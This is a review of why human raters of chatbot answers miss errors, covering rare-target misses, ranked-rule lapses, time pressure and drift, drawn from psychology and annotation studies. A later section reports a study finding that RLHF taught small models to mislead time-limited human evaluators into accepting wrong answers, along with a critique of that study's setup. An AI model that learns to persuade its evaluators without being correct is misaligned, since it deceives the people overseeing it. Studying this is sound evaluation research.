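In *Inattention and task switching performance*, Arabacı and Parris (2019) had people alternate between two simple tasks. Those who rated themselves as inattentive tended not to prepare for a switch in advance, especially when they could wait for a cue and react to it. A rater checking a dose may have no cue that it is wrong, and so has to remember to look it up.

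### When a familiar response takes over

A capture error happens when a familiar or recent response displaces the one a person meant to give. *Rule reactivation and capture errors in goal directed behaviour* (Roca, García and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of someone who turns on a computer to pay a bill, sees their email and starts answering messages instead.

The researchers also noticed capture errors in a common test of verbal fluency. People had a minute to list words beginning with P, then a minute to list animals. Four of the 52 people whose results they reviewed named an animal beginning with P, then went back to listing P words that weren't animals. Most of the 52 had some form of dementia, but one of the four was a healthy 70-year-old lawyer.

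An animal such as a panda fits both the old rule and the current one, and Roca and colleagues suspected that this overlap revives the old rule. To test this, they read short lists of digits and letters to 101 healthy adults, who repeated them under a rule that changed every 30 lists. At one point, for example, the rule changed from repeating digits in order to repeating them backwards. Some of the lists after that change, such as 2-8-8-2, had the same answer under either rule.

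Participants made more errors on the list right after one of these overlapping lists than on ordinary lists. The difference was modest and didn't appear in every task. When participants got a list wrong, they didn't necessarily go back to the old rule, so reviving that rule seems to have disrupted their performance more generally.

A rater comparing chatbot answers may have a habit of picking the better-written one. If that answer is usually the more accurate one, the habit and the guideline mostly lead to the same choice, as the two rules do on 2-8-8-2. Such pairs could keep the habit active until a pair like the paracetamol one comes up, where the better-written answer has the dangerous dose. This is a guess, because Roca and colleagues didn't study habits of this kind and looked only at the item right after an overlap.

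### Applying the wrong rule without noticing

When rules are ranked, people can apply a lower rule when they should apply a higher one. In the paracetamol guideline, for example, a serious error outweighs good writing. Niessen, Wickert and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the behavioural correlates of error awareness*, built an experiment called the speeded inference task around two ranked rules. After each choice, they asked people whether it had been correct.

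Four targets stay on the screen, for example a blue ball, a green ice cream, a red chair and a yellow bird. Two pictures then appear above them. Under rule 1, if either picture matches a target in both colour and kind, the participant picks that target. Rule 2 applies only if neither picture matches, and the participant then picks the target whose colour and kind are both missing from the pictures.

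If the pictures show a red ice cream and a yellow chair, nothing matches, and the answer is the blue ball. If they show a green ice cream and a red bird, the answer is the green ice cream. But these pictures also contain no ball and nothing blue, so anyone who skips rule 1 will pick the blue ball.

Participants had two seconds to choose at first, and the software then adjusted the limit to keep the task hard. In the first experiment, 21 people chose wrongly on 18% of trials. They made about as many errors under both rules, but they noticed 87% of their errors under rule 2 and only 49% under rule 1. A second experiment with 20 new people gave almost the same figures (87% and 48%).

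The second experiment also suggested why. In 76% of the errors on rule 1 trials, participants picked the answer that rule 2 would give, and they noticed only 36% of these errors. By a rough calculation, they noticed about 85% of their other errors on those trials, which is close to the rate under rule 2. So participants seem to have noticed most of their errors except when they correctly applied the wrong rule. Wrong choices also took longer on average than right ones (about 1.7 seconds against 1.4), so participants were not simply choosing too fast.

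A company therefore can't rely on raters to report their own doubts. In the first experiment, participants used the two "maybe" options in only 4% of their ratings. A rater may feel just as sure after correctly judging the writing when the rating should have depended on the dose.

In the second experiment, Niessen and colleagues also varied how often rule 1 applied. When its share of trials fell from 50% to 25%, the error rate hardly changed (16% to 18%), but the share of errors that participants noticed rose from 64% to 76%. This share could have risen even if participants were no more alert. Suppose people always notice 87% of errors under rule 2 and 48% under rule 1, and break both rules at the same rate. Making rule 1 rarer would then raise the overall share noticed by about ten points, because fewer errors would be of the kind that people tend to overlook.

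When rule 1 rose to 75% of trials, the error rate fell to 12.5% and participants noticed 64% of their errors. The same calculation predicts that they would notice about 58%, so something else probably changed too. Practice may have contributed, since everyone went through the three stages in the same order. The totals also don't show whether participants broke rule 1 more often once it was rare.

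### Why people miss what rarely occurs

Better evidence on rarity comes from visual search, in which people look for a target such as a T among Ls or a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people often miss targets that seldom appear. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that, in a simulated baggage task, the share of targets people missed rose fourfold when the proportion of trials with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

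Many later experiments had similar results. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe miss rates that rise from 10% to 30–40% or more solely because targets are rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* mentions miss rates of 40% or more among untrained people when targets appear in 10% of trials or fewer. Training doesn't remove the effect, since *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists radiologists and airport screeners among those prone to it.

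Rarity also matters when people look for several things at once, as raters do. *How did I miss that?* reports an experiment in which people searched simultaneously for specific objects and for anything in certain categories. When the category targets were rarer, people missed 37.5% of them but only 5% of the specific objects. Category targets were harder to find even when both kinds were equally common, and the gap closed only when they were four times as common as the specific objects.

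Some misses may be keypress errors. Fleck and Mitroff objected in a 2007 reply, *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, that searchers who repeatedly answer "absent" get into the habit of pressing that key and may press it too soon. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* accepts that this explains the effect in some circumstances. Such errors would matter less for raters who can change a rating before they submit it.

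### Missing a violation or being reluctant to report it

Someone who doesn't report a target may have failed to see it, or may have seen something suspicious and decided it didn't count. Failing to see targets lowers sensitivity (*d′*), while reluctance to report them raises the threshold for reporting (*c*).

When violations are rare, this reluctance to flag improves a rater's accuracy score. Suppose a rater with a d′ of 2.5 judges 1,000 answers, 20 of which violate the guidelines. A neutral threshold leads to about 2 misses and 104 false alarms, and a higher one (a *c* of 0.7) to about 6 misses and 25 false alarms. With the higher threshold, the rater makes far fewer errors in total but misses nearly three times as many violations. A company that scores raters on overall accuracy may therefore reward them for not flagging.

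Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons of rare targets (1–30% of trials) with common ones (40–60%) from 29 publications. Rarity made people much more reluctant to report a target, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, but had no reliable effect on sensitivity. The true effect on reluctance may be smaller, because small studies tended to report larger effects, a possible sign of publication bias, and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data. Time limits made no reliable difference to the effect on reluctance, although the tasks with strict limits were often simpler in other ways.

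The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that nothing was there, so people presumably learn to expect nothing. Without feedback, rarity can have the opposite effect. Caruso and colleagues recount that people who sort items along a continuum can widen the rare category to include milder cases. Raters who decide whether an error is "serious" make a similar judgement and may get little immediate feedback, so when serious errors are rare, they might flag too many errors instead of too few.

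Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, offer a different explanation. They analysed data from 60 people who looked for a T among Ls on 1,420 screens. The target appeared on 10% of the screens for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the screens, participants said whether they had been thinking about the task. They missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and in most statistical comparisons, rarity explained little once the researchers took mind wandering into account. The researchers still think rarity has some direct effect.

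Participants whose minds had wandered missed more targets and also reported more that weren't there, which suggests lower sensitivity. This is hard to reconcile with the pattern Caruso and colleagues found. One online experiment with simple letters, in which people judged their own inattention, isn't enough to overturn the results of 29 publications. But some people's minds may wander while other people become reluctant to report targets, and an average over many studies could hide this difference.

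Dewis and colleagues also cite eye-tracking studies in which people who missed rare targets had often never looked directly at them. When people did look at a rare target, they were more likely to dismiss it than if such targets had been common. A rater could likewise fail to look up a dose, or look it up and decide the discrepancy was too small to matter.

Attempts to reduce the effect suggest that haste isn't the main cause. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven changes to the task, including forcing people to respond more slowly. Only bursts of common targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare ones, but the bursts also increased false alarms, as a lower threshold for reporting a target would. Incentives may help too. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets more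 quickly and accurately under unequal rewards than under equal ones, though rarity influenced them more than reward did.

### Sorting annotation errors by cause

There are fewer experiments on annotators. *Modeling and mitigating human annotation errors to design efficient stream processing systems* (Pandey, Purohit and colleagues, 2022) borrows a distinction between mistakes and slips from research on human error. Annotators make mistakes when they haven't grasped a category or have the wrong idea of it, and slips when they understand the category but don't recall it when they need it. Further training in the category is likely to help only with mistakes.

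Pandey and colleagues suggest that the order of items can cause slips in two ways. After a run of similar items, the label an annotator has just been using may come to mind too easily, so they apply it where it doesn't belong. An annotator may also forget to consider a category that hasn't come up for a long time. The framework also covers errors due to haste, workload and stress, but the researchers left these for later work, so their experiments don't test time pressure.

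In the first experiment, three graduate students sorted 800 tweets from Hurricane Harvey into four categories, such as infrastructure damage and affected individuals. The longer it had been since a category last came up, the less likely they were to label its next example correctly. But few of the gaps were long, and one student often disagreed with the other two (kappas of 0.46 and 0.48), so this is weak evidence.

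In the second experiment, crowdworkers labelled sequences of about 20 tweets, three of which were about affected individuals. In one version, two of the three came near the start and the third came at the end, after a long gap. Crowdworkers mislabelled the first 32% of the time, the second 18% and the third 48%. The researchers swapped the three tweets between positions, so the rise wasn't due to one harder tweet.

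Tiredness is also an unlikely explanation. In another version, the three tweets were evenly spaced and the last again came late, but crowdworkers mislabelled it only 18% of the time. The figures are rough because one version had 44 responses and the other had 38. The researchers also didn't test whether each crowdworker understood the category, so some of the supposed slips may have been mistakes.

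Their remedy is to schedule items so that annotators don't go too long without seeing rare categories. It uses a classifier, a program that learns from the annotators' labels and predicts the category of each new tweet. The scheduler gives every category a score of E × e^(−ΔT), where ΔT is the time between the category's last two appearances and E reflects the classifier's errors after it learns from that category. A category that has come up twice in quick succession gets a high score. The scheduler leaves the category with the highest score out of the next batch, which makes room for the others.

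Pandey and colleagues tested the scheduler only on a simulated annotator, whose chance of error depends on *t*, the time since the correct category last appeared:

error = γ / (1 + e^(λ − αt)).

With values estimated from the crowd experiment (γ = 0.75, λ = 0.9025 and α = 0.0434), the formula gives a chance of error of about 22% when *t* is 0, 37% when it is 20 and 59% when it is 50. The scheduler produced better classifiers than two other ways of choosing tweets when the annotator was forgetful, but all three methods did about equally well when the annotator never made errors. So scheduling helps if people forget in the way the formula assumes, but an experiment with about 20 tweets can't show whether they do so over longer gaps.

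Scheduling also depends on a program that can recognise the rare category in advance. If a program could reliably find answers with wrong doses, a company would hardly need raters to look for them. A program could more easily find answers that mention any dose, and the company could space those out.

### A guideline with twelve rules

None of these experiments involved rating chatbot answers, so applying their results to that work is an inference from simpler tasks. A hypothetical guideline might have twelve rules. Eleven concern qualities that a rater has to consider in nearly every answer, such as relevance, layout and politeness. The other, rule nine, requires the rater to look up any medicine dose, but only 2% of answers mention one.

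A rater who judges 100 answers a day would see an average of two that include a dose. If these turn up at random, the rater would see none on about 13% of days. The rater also has to fit the other eleven rules into the same plan for the task. Leaving out rule nine doesn't change the verdict on 98% of answers, so a shortcut that skips it nearly always works.

Then the rater gets a well-written answer that gives the wrong dose. The other eleven rules all support a good rating, much as rule 2 led people to the blue ball. The rater has applied those eleven correctly and so may not suspect an error. A rater who does look up the dose might still let a small discrepancy pass, because the doses in earlier answers were nearly always fine.

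The company might not notice either. If the rater misrated 40% of the answers that mention a dose, this would affect only 0.8% of their labels. A random sample of 50 gold items would have a 36% chance of including no answer that mentions a dose.

Raters could lapse less often than the laboratory figures suggest. They usually have minutes instead of seconds and can reread the guideline, and seeing a number followed by "mg" may be enough to remind them of rule nine. But they have many more rules to follow than the people in these experiments, and they may do the work all day.

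The company could test which of these explanations applies. If raters forget rule nine between uses, their errors should increase with the number of answers since the last one that contained a dose. If they are reluctant to flag, they will have looked up the doses, and most of their errors will be on borderline cases. If the other rules crowd out rule nine, giving a random half of the raters a shorter guideline should make them apply rule nine more reliably than the rest, even to answers that the deleted rules didn't affect.

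## What happens to accuracy when judgements must be made faster?

Hurrying causes errors even on tasks with a single rule that nobody forgets, because people who decide sooner have seen less of the evidence. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy trade-off. The loss of accuracy varies widely. In one experiment, readers under a time limit were right about half as often as readers without one, but in other experiments a limit did no measurable harm.

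### Deciding on less evidence

The drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use for quick choices between two options, describes the trade-off mathematically. A rater comparing two responses keeps a running tally of the evidence. The tally starts at zero, rises when something favours the correct response and falls when something favours the other. Its average speed towards the correct response is the drift, *v*, and *s* is the size of the random ups and downs along the way. The rater decides as soon as the tally reaches a threshold, +*a* for the correct response or −*a* for the wrong one. (Drift in this sense has nothing to do with a gradual change in a rater's standards. The threshold here is an amount of evidence, not how bad an answer has to look before the rater flags it.)

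The chance of a correct choice is

1 / (1 + e^(−2av/s²)).

With *v* and *s* both equal to 1, a rater with a threshold of 1 is right 88% of the time. Halving the threshold to 0.5 lowers accuracy to 73%. The average decision time is (a/v) × tanh(av/s²), where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1. Halving the threshold cuts this time from 0.76 units to 0.23, so the rater decides more than three times as fast but makes a little over twice as many errors per decision. Doubling the threshold from 1 to 2 would raise accuracy to 98%, but the average decision would take two and a half times as long.

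Hurrying lowers accuracy most on items of moderate difficulty. Halving the threshold from 1 to 0.5 lowers accuracy only from 99.8% to 95% when the evidence is strong (*v* = 3), and from 62% to 56% when it is weak (*v* = 0.25). The second drop is small because the rater was already close to guessing. An experiment with very easy or very hard items may therefore find little effect of time pressure.

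In this model, more time can reduce accuracy. Suppose a rater reads the two paracetamol responses but doesn't look up the dose. Nearly everything they notice favours the well-written response with the dangerous dose, so the drift towards the correct choice is negative. With *v* = −0.5, accuracy falls from 38% at a threshold of 0.5 to 27% at a threshold of 1, so rereading both responses carefully without checking the dose makes the rater more likely to pick the wrong one.

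The model assumes that evidence arrives at a steady average rate. It doesn't account for rules that raters skip or text they never read. Looking up a dose is closer to an all-or-nothing step, since a rater who is halfway through has learned almost nothing about the dose. Suppose the look-up takes between 60 and 120 seconds, with every duration equally likely, and that raters are right 95% of the time if they finish it and 30% of the time if they don't. Accuracy would be 95% with a limit of 120 seconds or more, about 63% at 90 seconds, and 30% at 60 seconds or less. Cutting the limit from three minutes to two would therefore have no effect, but cutting it from two minutes to one would lower accuracy from 95% to 30%.

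### Judging relevance against the clock

Time limits did little or no harm in the experiments closest to search rating. In *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments* (Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues, 2016), workers on the platform CrowdFlower judged whether documents were relevant to a topic, some under various time limits and others under none. The study measured quality by how well the workers agreed with editors' judgements of the same documents. Time limits improved agreement, which was highest when workers had 25 to 30 seconds per document.

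In the drift-diffusion model, a rater who lowers the threshold becomes less accurate as long as the evidence points the right way, so the improvement must come from something else. Maddalena, whose doctoral thesis *Crowdsourcing Relevance* presents the four experiments behind this result, suggests that too much time may encourage distraction or attract lazy workers. If so, the time limit helped either by keeping workers attentive or by changing who took the job, and employees who were already concentrating might gain nothing. The figure of 25 to 30 seconds is also less reliable than the broader finding, because the best of several limits probably did best partly by chance.

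In the thesis *The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts on Relevance Assessing Behavior*, Rahbariasl (2018) compared time limits of 15, 30 and 60 seconds for judging the relevance of documents. Participants saw either full documents or paragraph-long excerpts that an algorithm had selected as most relevant. The text disappeared when the time was up, but participants could still answer afterwards, so the limit restricted reading more than deciding. The quality of judgements differed slightly, but not significantly, between the three limits. Participants judged excerpts much faster than full documents and at least as well, in most cases better.

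The thesis had no group without a time limit, so it can't show whether even 60 seconds was too short. Errors in the labels that researchers treat as correct may also hide some of the loss of accuracy. Rahbariasl cites work by the US standards agency NIST in which people hired to judge documents agreed less than half the time with the people who had thought up the topics. If a random 10% of the labels treated as correct in a two-way judgement are wrong, a true five-point fall in accuracy appears as four points. If 25% are wrong, it appears as two and a half points, which a small study could easily miss.

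Judging whether a document is about bear attacks is also unusually quick. The title and first few lines are often enough, and the success of the excerpts suggests that participants rarely needed the rest. Google's raters make a similar judgement when they decide whether a result is on the right subject, but they need longer to check a website's reputation.

### Five or ten seconds to search a bag

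Airport screeners must search the whole bag, because a weapon may be anywhere in it. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, randomly gave novices either five or ten seconds to decide whether an X-ray image contained a gun or knife. The analysis covers 45 people who each judged 240 images, half of which contained a weapon. An automated aid gave advice on half the trials.

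Participants saw the whole image for a fifth of a second. It then went grey, and they had to move a small window with the mouse to uncover it piece by piece. This let the researchers measure how much each person searched.

Participants were right 90.4% of the time when they had ten seconds and 83.7% of the time when they had five. The five-second group missed about 9 percentage points more of the weapons, and its false-alarm rate was about 4 points higher. Sensitivity (using a measure closely related to *d′*) fell from 2.81 to 1.96, so that group was worse at telling dangerous bags from safe ones.

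The hurried group also seemed more reluctant to report a weapon. Part of this shift may come from the scoring, because the researchers counted a late answer as "no weapon", and participants knew this. That rule counts some slow searches as misses, but it can't explain the extra false alarms. Rieger and colleagues also excluded three people from the five-second group who had stopped responding or searching in the second half. They may have coped worst with the time limit, so the results could understate the harm.

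The search patterns suggest where the errors came from. Rieger and colleagues started from a standard account of search, in which a person inspects one thing at a time and stops on finding a target. On this account, a person can report a weapon early but must search the whole bag to clear it, so a time limit should mostly shorten the searches that end in "no weapon". Among correct answers, the average time to clear a bag fell from roughly 6.5 seconds to 4, while the time to report a weapon fell only from about 3.1 seconds to 2.4. The hurried group moved the window faster and, when there was no weapon, uncovered less of the image before saying so.

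A guideline with many rules has the same structure. A rater can fail an answer after finding one serious violation, but can properly pass it only after checking every rule. Raters short of time will therefore probably miss real violations more often than they report ones that aren't there. Even raters who know exactly what to look for, as the novices did, can stop looking too soon.

The novices were students or members of the public who earned nine euros or course credit. Each search took seconds, and the mouse window made searching artificially awkward. The 6.7-point loss is therefore not a reliable estimate of what people who rate chatbot answers would lose.

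### When radiologists read faster

Radiologists' work is a better comparison in some respects, because they have years of training and usually take minutes over a scan. In a pilot study, *The Effect of Faster Reporting Speed for Imaging Studies*, Sokolovskaya, Shinde and colleagues (2015) had five radiologists read CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed and at about twice that speed. The 53 scans covered four levels of difficulty.

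The radiologists made major misses in 6 of 60 reports (10%) at normal speed and 16 of 60 (about 27%) at the faster speed. Four of the five radiologists had more major misses when they hurried. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.032), but its size is very uncertain. The 95% Wilson intervals are about 5% to 20% for the normal speed and about 17% to 39% for the faster one. These intervals are probably too narrow, because they are calculated as if the 60 reports were independent, although only five people wrote them.

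Sokolovskaya called for a larger study at several hospitals, with cases closer to an average workload, in an interview titled *Increasing Speed Of Radiology Interpretations Increases Interpretation Errors* (2015). Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* summarises an article on the question by Muroff and Berlin, who found that much of the published research used few radiologists and few scans. They accept such small samples in a pilot but object when people apply the results to all radiologists.

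Studies of ordinary practice have found weaker links between speed and errors. *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?*, published by AuntMinnieEurope, reports that CT scans on which a radiologist made an error had taken 25.8 minutes on average, compared with 25.0 for scans without an error. But the times varied so much and the samples were so small that a real difference of several minutes could have gone unnoticed.

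A much larger study, *Computed tomographic colonography*, looked at 4,862 scans of the colon. It compared radiologists by how long they spent on scans they judged normal, which excludes the extra time they presumably spend describing growths when they find them. Radiologists who took longer on normal scans found slightly more polyps, and each 16% increase in reading time was associated with a 1% increase in the detection rate (p = 0.028).

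That slope is much shallower than the pilot's results would suggest, but the two studies measured different things. In the pilot, the same people had to work faster than usual. The colon study compared people who had presumably settled into their own speeds, and a fast reader may be fast because they are skilled. A company that cuts its time limit is doing something closer to the pilot, so it can't conclude that a shorter limit is safe just because its fastest raters do as well as its slowest.

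### Readers with 45 seconds and readers with an hour

Reading experiments are even more like judging AI answers. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) created *QuALITY*, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories and articles that average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and used a time limit to find out which questions a person could answer by skimming.

Timed readers could study a question and its four options for as long as they liked. They then had 40 seconds with the passage, which they could search for keywords, and five more seconds to answer. Untimed readers spent about 50 to 60 minutes on one passage and its 20 questions. Both groups came from the same pool of 45 crowdworkers, who had all passed a reading test.

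Timed readers were right 48.2% of the time, while individual untimed readers agreed with the final answer 91.2% of the time. Guessing at random among the four options would give 25%. If readers guessed this way whenever they didn't know the answer, the timed readers knew about 31% of the answers and the untimed readers about 88%.

The design exaggerates this gap because Pang and colleagues paid question writers a bonus for clear questions that most timed readers got wrong. The untimed readers also helped to set the final answers by majority vote, which raises their own score. But when three new readers answered a sample of 367 questions, their majority choice matched the final answer 93.5% of the time, so the high untimed score isn't only a result of those readers' own votes.

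The 45-second limit also did less harm as readers gained experience. Timed readers improved from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, though they were still far behind the untimed readers. The researchers think the timed readers learned better ways to search.

In a follow-up that varied the time limit, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) took questions from a draft of the same collection and reduced each to two options. Some readers saw only the passage, others also saw short extracts supporting each option, and a third group saw the passage, extracts and written arguments. In a pilot with 55 readers, the researchers tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds and found "virtually no difference in performance". Readers were slightly less accurate with 120 seconds than with 90. The limits changed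 from one round to the next, so practice may have affected the comparison.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the large gap that Pang and colleagues found, because two minutes is still very short for such a passage. Someone who reads 250 words a minute could read 5% of a 5,000-word story in one minute and 10% in two. Parrish and colleagues also say that 120 seconds may still have been too short.

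In the main experiment, 194 people had 90 seconds per question. Those who saw only the passage were right about two-thirds of the time. After the same correction for guessing, they knew roughly a third of the answers, hardly more than the readers who had 45 seconds and four options. The two groups faced somewhat different questions, so the comparison is rough. Most people answered before the 90 seconds were up, and those who took longer on average were no more accurate.

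### Checking AI answers in three to ten minutes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge AI outputs under a time limit, before and after the models underwent RLHF. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to check each answer to a QuALITY question. They saw the passage, two options, and the model's choice with an argument for it. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. The models were small, with about seven billion parameters each.

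The researchers trained the question-answering model once with a reward model built for this task and once with one built from general preference comparisons.

| Task and reward model | Wrong judgements before RLHF | Wrong judgements after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
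| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Error rates were high even before RLHF. Random guessing would have been wrong half the time, and readers who had three minutes with the passage did only slightly better.

Wen and colleagues never varied the time limit, so their experiment can't separate the effect of time pressure from the difficulty of the task. The readers used up their three minutes and the programmers took about nine of their ten, but that doesn't mean a little more time would have helped. Readers in the 2022 experiment had half as long for similar questions and made fewer errors, although the two experiments differed in their readers and in what the readers saw. Something other than the time limit must explain at least part of that difference.

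The time limit was the same before and after the model was trained, so it can't by itself explain why errors increased. Reduced effort is an unlikely explanation too, because the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs (558 seconds, compared with 540 before training).

Wen and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF can teach a model to convince people without making it more correct. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that the training was ordinary. They read the code and found that the reward model for the reading task was not given the story, so it couldn't check whether an answer was right. The model being trained received only a shortened story. They used GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, and it classified 86–88% of the examples as no longer containing enough information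 to answer the question. In the programming task, the code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions.

The critics then repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had it reason step by step before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had not improved in the original setup.

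This is good evidence that the original result depends on the setup, but it doesn't show which part of the setup was responsible. When the critics shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model, but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance and the pattern they were looking for, rising reward with falling correctness, didn't return. So the missing text can't be the whole explanation, although they write in their summary that the pattern was "entirely due to" it. They didn't test the new model and the step-by-step reasoning separately, rerun the other two settings or repeat the study with human evaluators.

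According to the critics, the original researchers replied that they had limited the information deliberately, to reflect how people actually judge. People with three minutes can't check a long story thoroughly, so it is reasonable to study a reward model with incomplete information. But the original paper doesn't mention that the reward model was given none of the story or that the other model was given only a fragment, so readers could easily have assumed its setup was typical.

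The human error rates are still valid measurements of how these people judged these outputs, as is the increase in those rates after training, which was statistically significant in all three settings. It is now unclear whether a developer who gave the models complete inputs would see the same increase. The critics' one rerun suggests that the developer might not see it in the reading task, but the critics still consider the general risk plausible.

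The students' error rate in judging the untrained programming model's work may be the most useful figure for anyone who sets time limits, because the dispute over training doesn't affect it. The critics measured that model's accuracy at about 35%, so an evaluator who rejected every program without reading it would have been wrong about 35% of the time. The students, who had ten minutes and could run tests, were wrong 31.3% of the time, and nobody knows how much better they would have done with an hour.

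### Does it matter how much evidence a rule requires?

One explanation for these mixed results is that a time limit reduces accuracy only slightly when a first look is enough, but more when a correct judgement requires checking all the evidence. The experiments that varied the time allowed fit this explanation reasonably well.

| Experiment | Change in time | Result | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
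| Maddalena and colleagues | No limit to 25–30 seconds | Better agreement with editors | Often a first look |
| Rahbariasl | 60 seconds to 15 | No significant difference | Often a first look |
| Rieger and colleagues | 10 seconds to 5 | Accuracy down from 90% to 84% | The whole image, to clear a bag |
| Sokolovskaya and colleagues | About twice the normal speed | Major misses up from 10% to 27% | The whole scan |
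| Pang and colleagues | No limit to 45 seconds | Accuracy down from 91% to 48% | Usually a long paragraph or more |
| Parrish and colleagues | 120 seconds to 60 | Virtually no difference | Usually a long paragraph or more |

But the experiments also differ in their participants, materials and how strict their time limits were, and any of these differences could produce the same pattern. Comparisons within a single experiment are more convincing.

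Pang and colleagues added their own questions that a keyword search could answer, such as who speaks a particular line. Readers got 83.8% of these right in the same 45 seconds. Nobody answered them without a time limit, but even if untimed readers had got every one right, the limit would have lowered accuracy by at most about 16 points, compared with about 43 on the ordinary questions.

The luggage experiment allows a similar comparison, because 70% of the weapons in each half of the experiment were in the same quarter of the image, so participants could learn to look there first. They found weapons equally often in that quarter and elsewhere when they had ten seconds, but did 4.8 points worse elsewhere when they had five. Combined with the overall detection rates, this means that the shorter limit lowered detection by about 8 points in the usual quarter and about 13 points elsewhere. So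 hurrying makes people miss more evidence even where they look first, though the effect is larger elsewhere.

Untimed readers estimated that 26% of the questions most timed readers got wrong required at least a third of the passage, compared with 22% of the other questions. The gap would probably be wider if the amount of text were the main reason for the timed readers' errors. However, the estimates were very unreliable (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.12), which could hide a real difference. The questions most timed readers got wrong were also harder for readers with no time limit, who answered 89% of them correctly and 97% of the rest, so some of the errors were due to the difficulty of the questions themselves.

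The explanation also needs to be extended to account for the readers who did no better with two minutes than with one. A time limit matters most when it is close to the time the necessary check takes, such as the one to two minutes for the look-up in the example. Raters given much longer than that have time to spare, while those given much less rely mostly on a first look, so a little more time doesn't help them.

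If a company cuts its time limit from three minutes to two and accuracy on gold items stays at 80%, it could easily misread the result. Raters may have had enough time under both limits, or too little under both. To find out, the company could give a random group of raters no limit. If they also score 80%, the limits are probably harmless, but if they score 95%, even three minutes was too short. The company would have to score items that require a look-up separately, because easy gold items could hide a loss of accuracy on them.

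## Do raters stay consistent over long runs of similar items?

A rater who has enough time for every item may still judge the five-hundredth answer differently from the first. Suppose a rater catches 80% of wrong doses in the first hour of a shift. If the figure falls to 70% by the fourth hour and recovers by the next morning, the likely cause is fatigue. If it falls to 70% over six weeks and a night's rest makes no difference, the rater has drifted, perhaps by coming to treat the look-up as optional. A rater's judgements can also be unstable even if the average stays at 80% all year, because the rater misses different doses each time the same answers are repeated.

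Few studies of annotators can separate these patterns, because doing so takes a dated record of every label, items that come back, or both.

### Hate-speech labels over a session

*Improving Annotation Quality*, a doctoral thesis (Beck, 2025), describes an experiment that Beck and four colleagues ran, in which a large group of annotators judged whether statements were hateful or offensive. The more statements annotators had already judged, the less likely they were to call the next one hateful or offensive. The effect was statistically significant but small.

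Tiredness could explain this if "not offensive" is the easier answer. Annotators may also get used to abuse, so that a statement that looked shocking at the start looks mild after fifty worse ones. Or they may have flagged too much at first and then settled on a better standard, in which case the later labels are more accurate. The direction of the change doesn't show which explanation is right. A break halfway through would help distinguish them, since a tired annotator should recover afterwards, while one who had settled on a new standard should keep to it.

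Even a small shift in judgment can matter if all annotators see the items in the same order. If 52% of them would call a borderline post offensive at the start of a session but only 48% would at the end, then with enough annotators, the majority label depends on where the post comes in the list.

### Three students and 3,565 tweets

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed record of annotators' work over weeks. Three students of African languages labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. They practised on 65 tweets and discussed their disagreements, then worked through seven batches of 500 between mid-March and late May. The platform recorded the time of every label.

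Agreement fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, with the largest drop between the fourth (0.82) and the fifth (0.64). The researchers used Randolph's kappa, which with five labels puts chance agreement at 20%, so the share of matching labels between any two annotators fell from about 94% to 68%. Fleiss' kappa, estimated from the mix of labels in the finished dataset, would fall further, from roughly 0.90 to 0.50. The overall kappa of 0.76, excellent by a common rule of thumb, doesn't show this decline. Agreement also declined across batches in an earlier dataset of tweets in Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá, but its creators didn't investigate why.

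Most of the disagreements were between negative and neutral (1,448 pairs of labels, compared with 420 for positive and neutral). Under the guideline's rule for this boundary, a factual statement about a bad event is neutral, and explicitly evaluative language makes a tweet negative. So some of the later disagreements may be lapses, but the researchers point out that Setswana political commentary is often indirect or ironic, and the rule doesn't cover irony well.

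Later tweets might also have been harder. Abdulmumin and colleagues checked two rough signs of difficulty, the length of a tweet and how confidently software identified its language as Setswana, and neither made much difference to agreement. A late batch could still have contained more irony. The fifth batch also coincided with the students' assignment deadlines and tests.

### Speed and runs of identical labels

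The annotators got faster, from about 20 seconds per tweet in training to under nine by the sixth batch, but speed didn't predict agreement. They spent about as long on tweets where all three agreed as on tweets where all three differed. They sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable. Agreement dropped most sharply later, after their pace had levelled off. The researchers conclude that the annotators became less engaged, which made them faster and less consistent.

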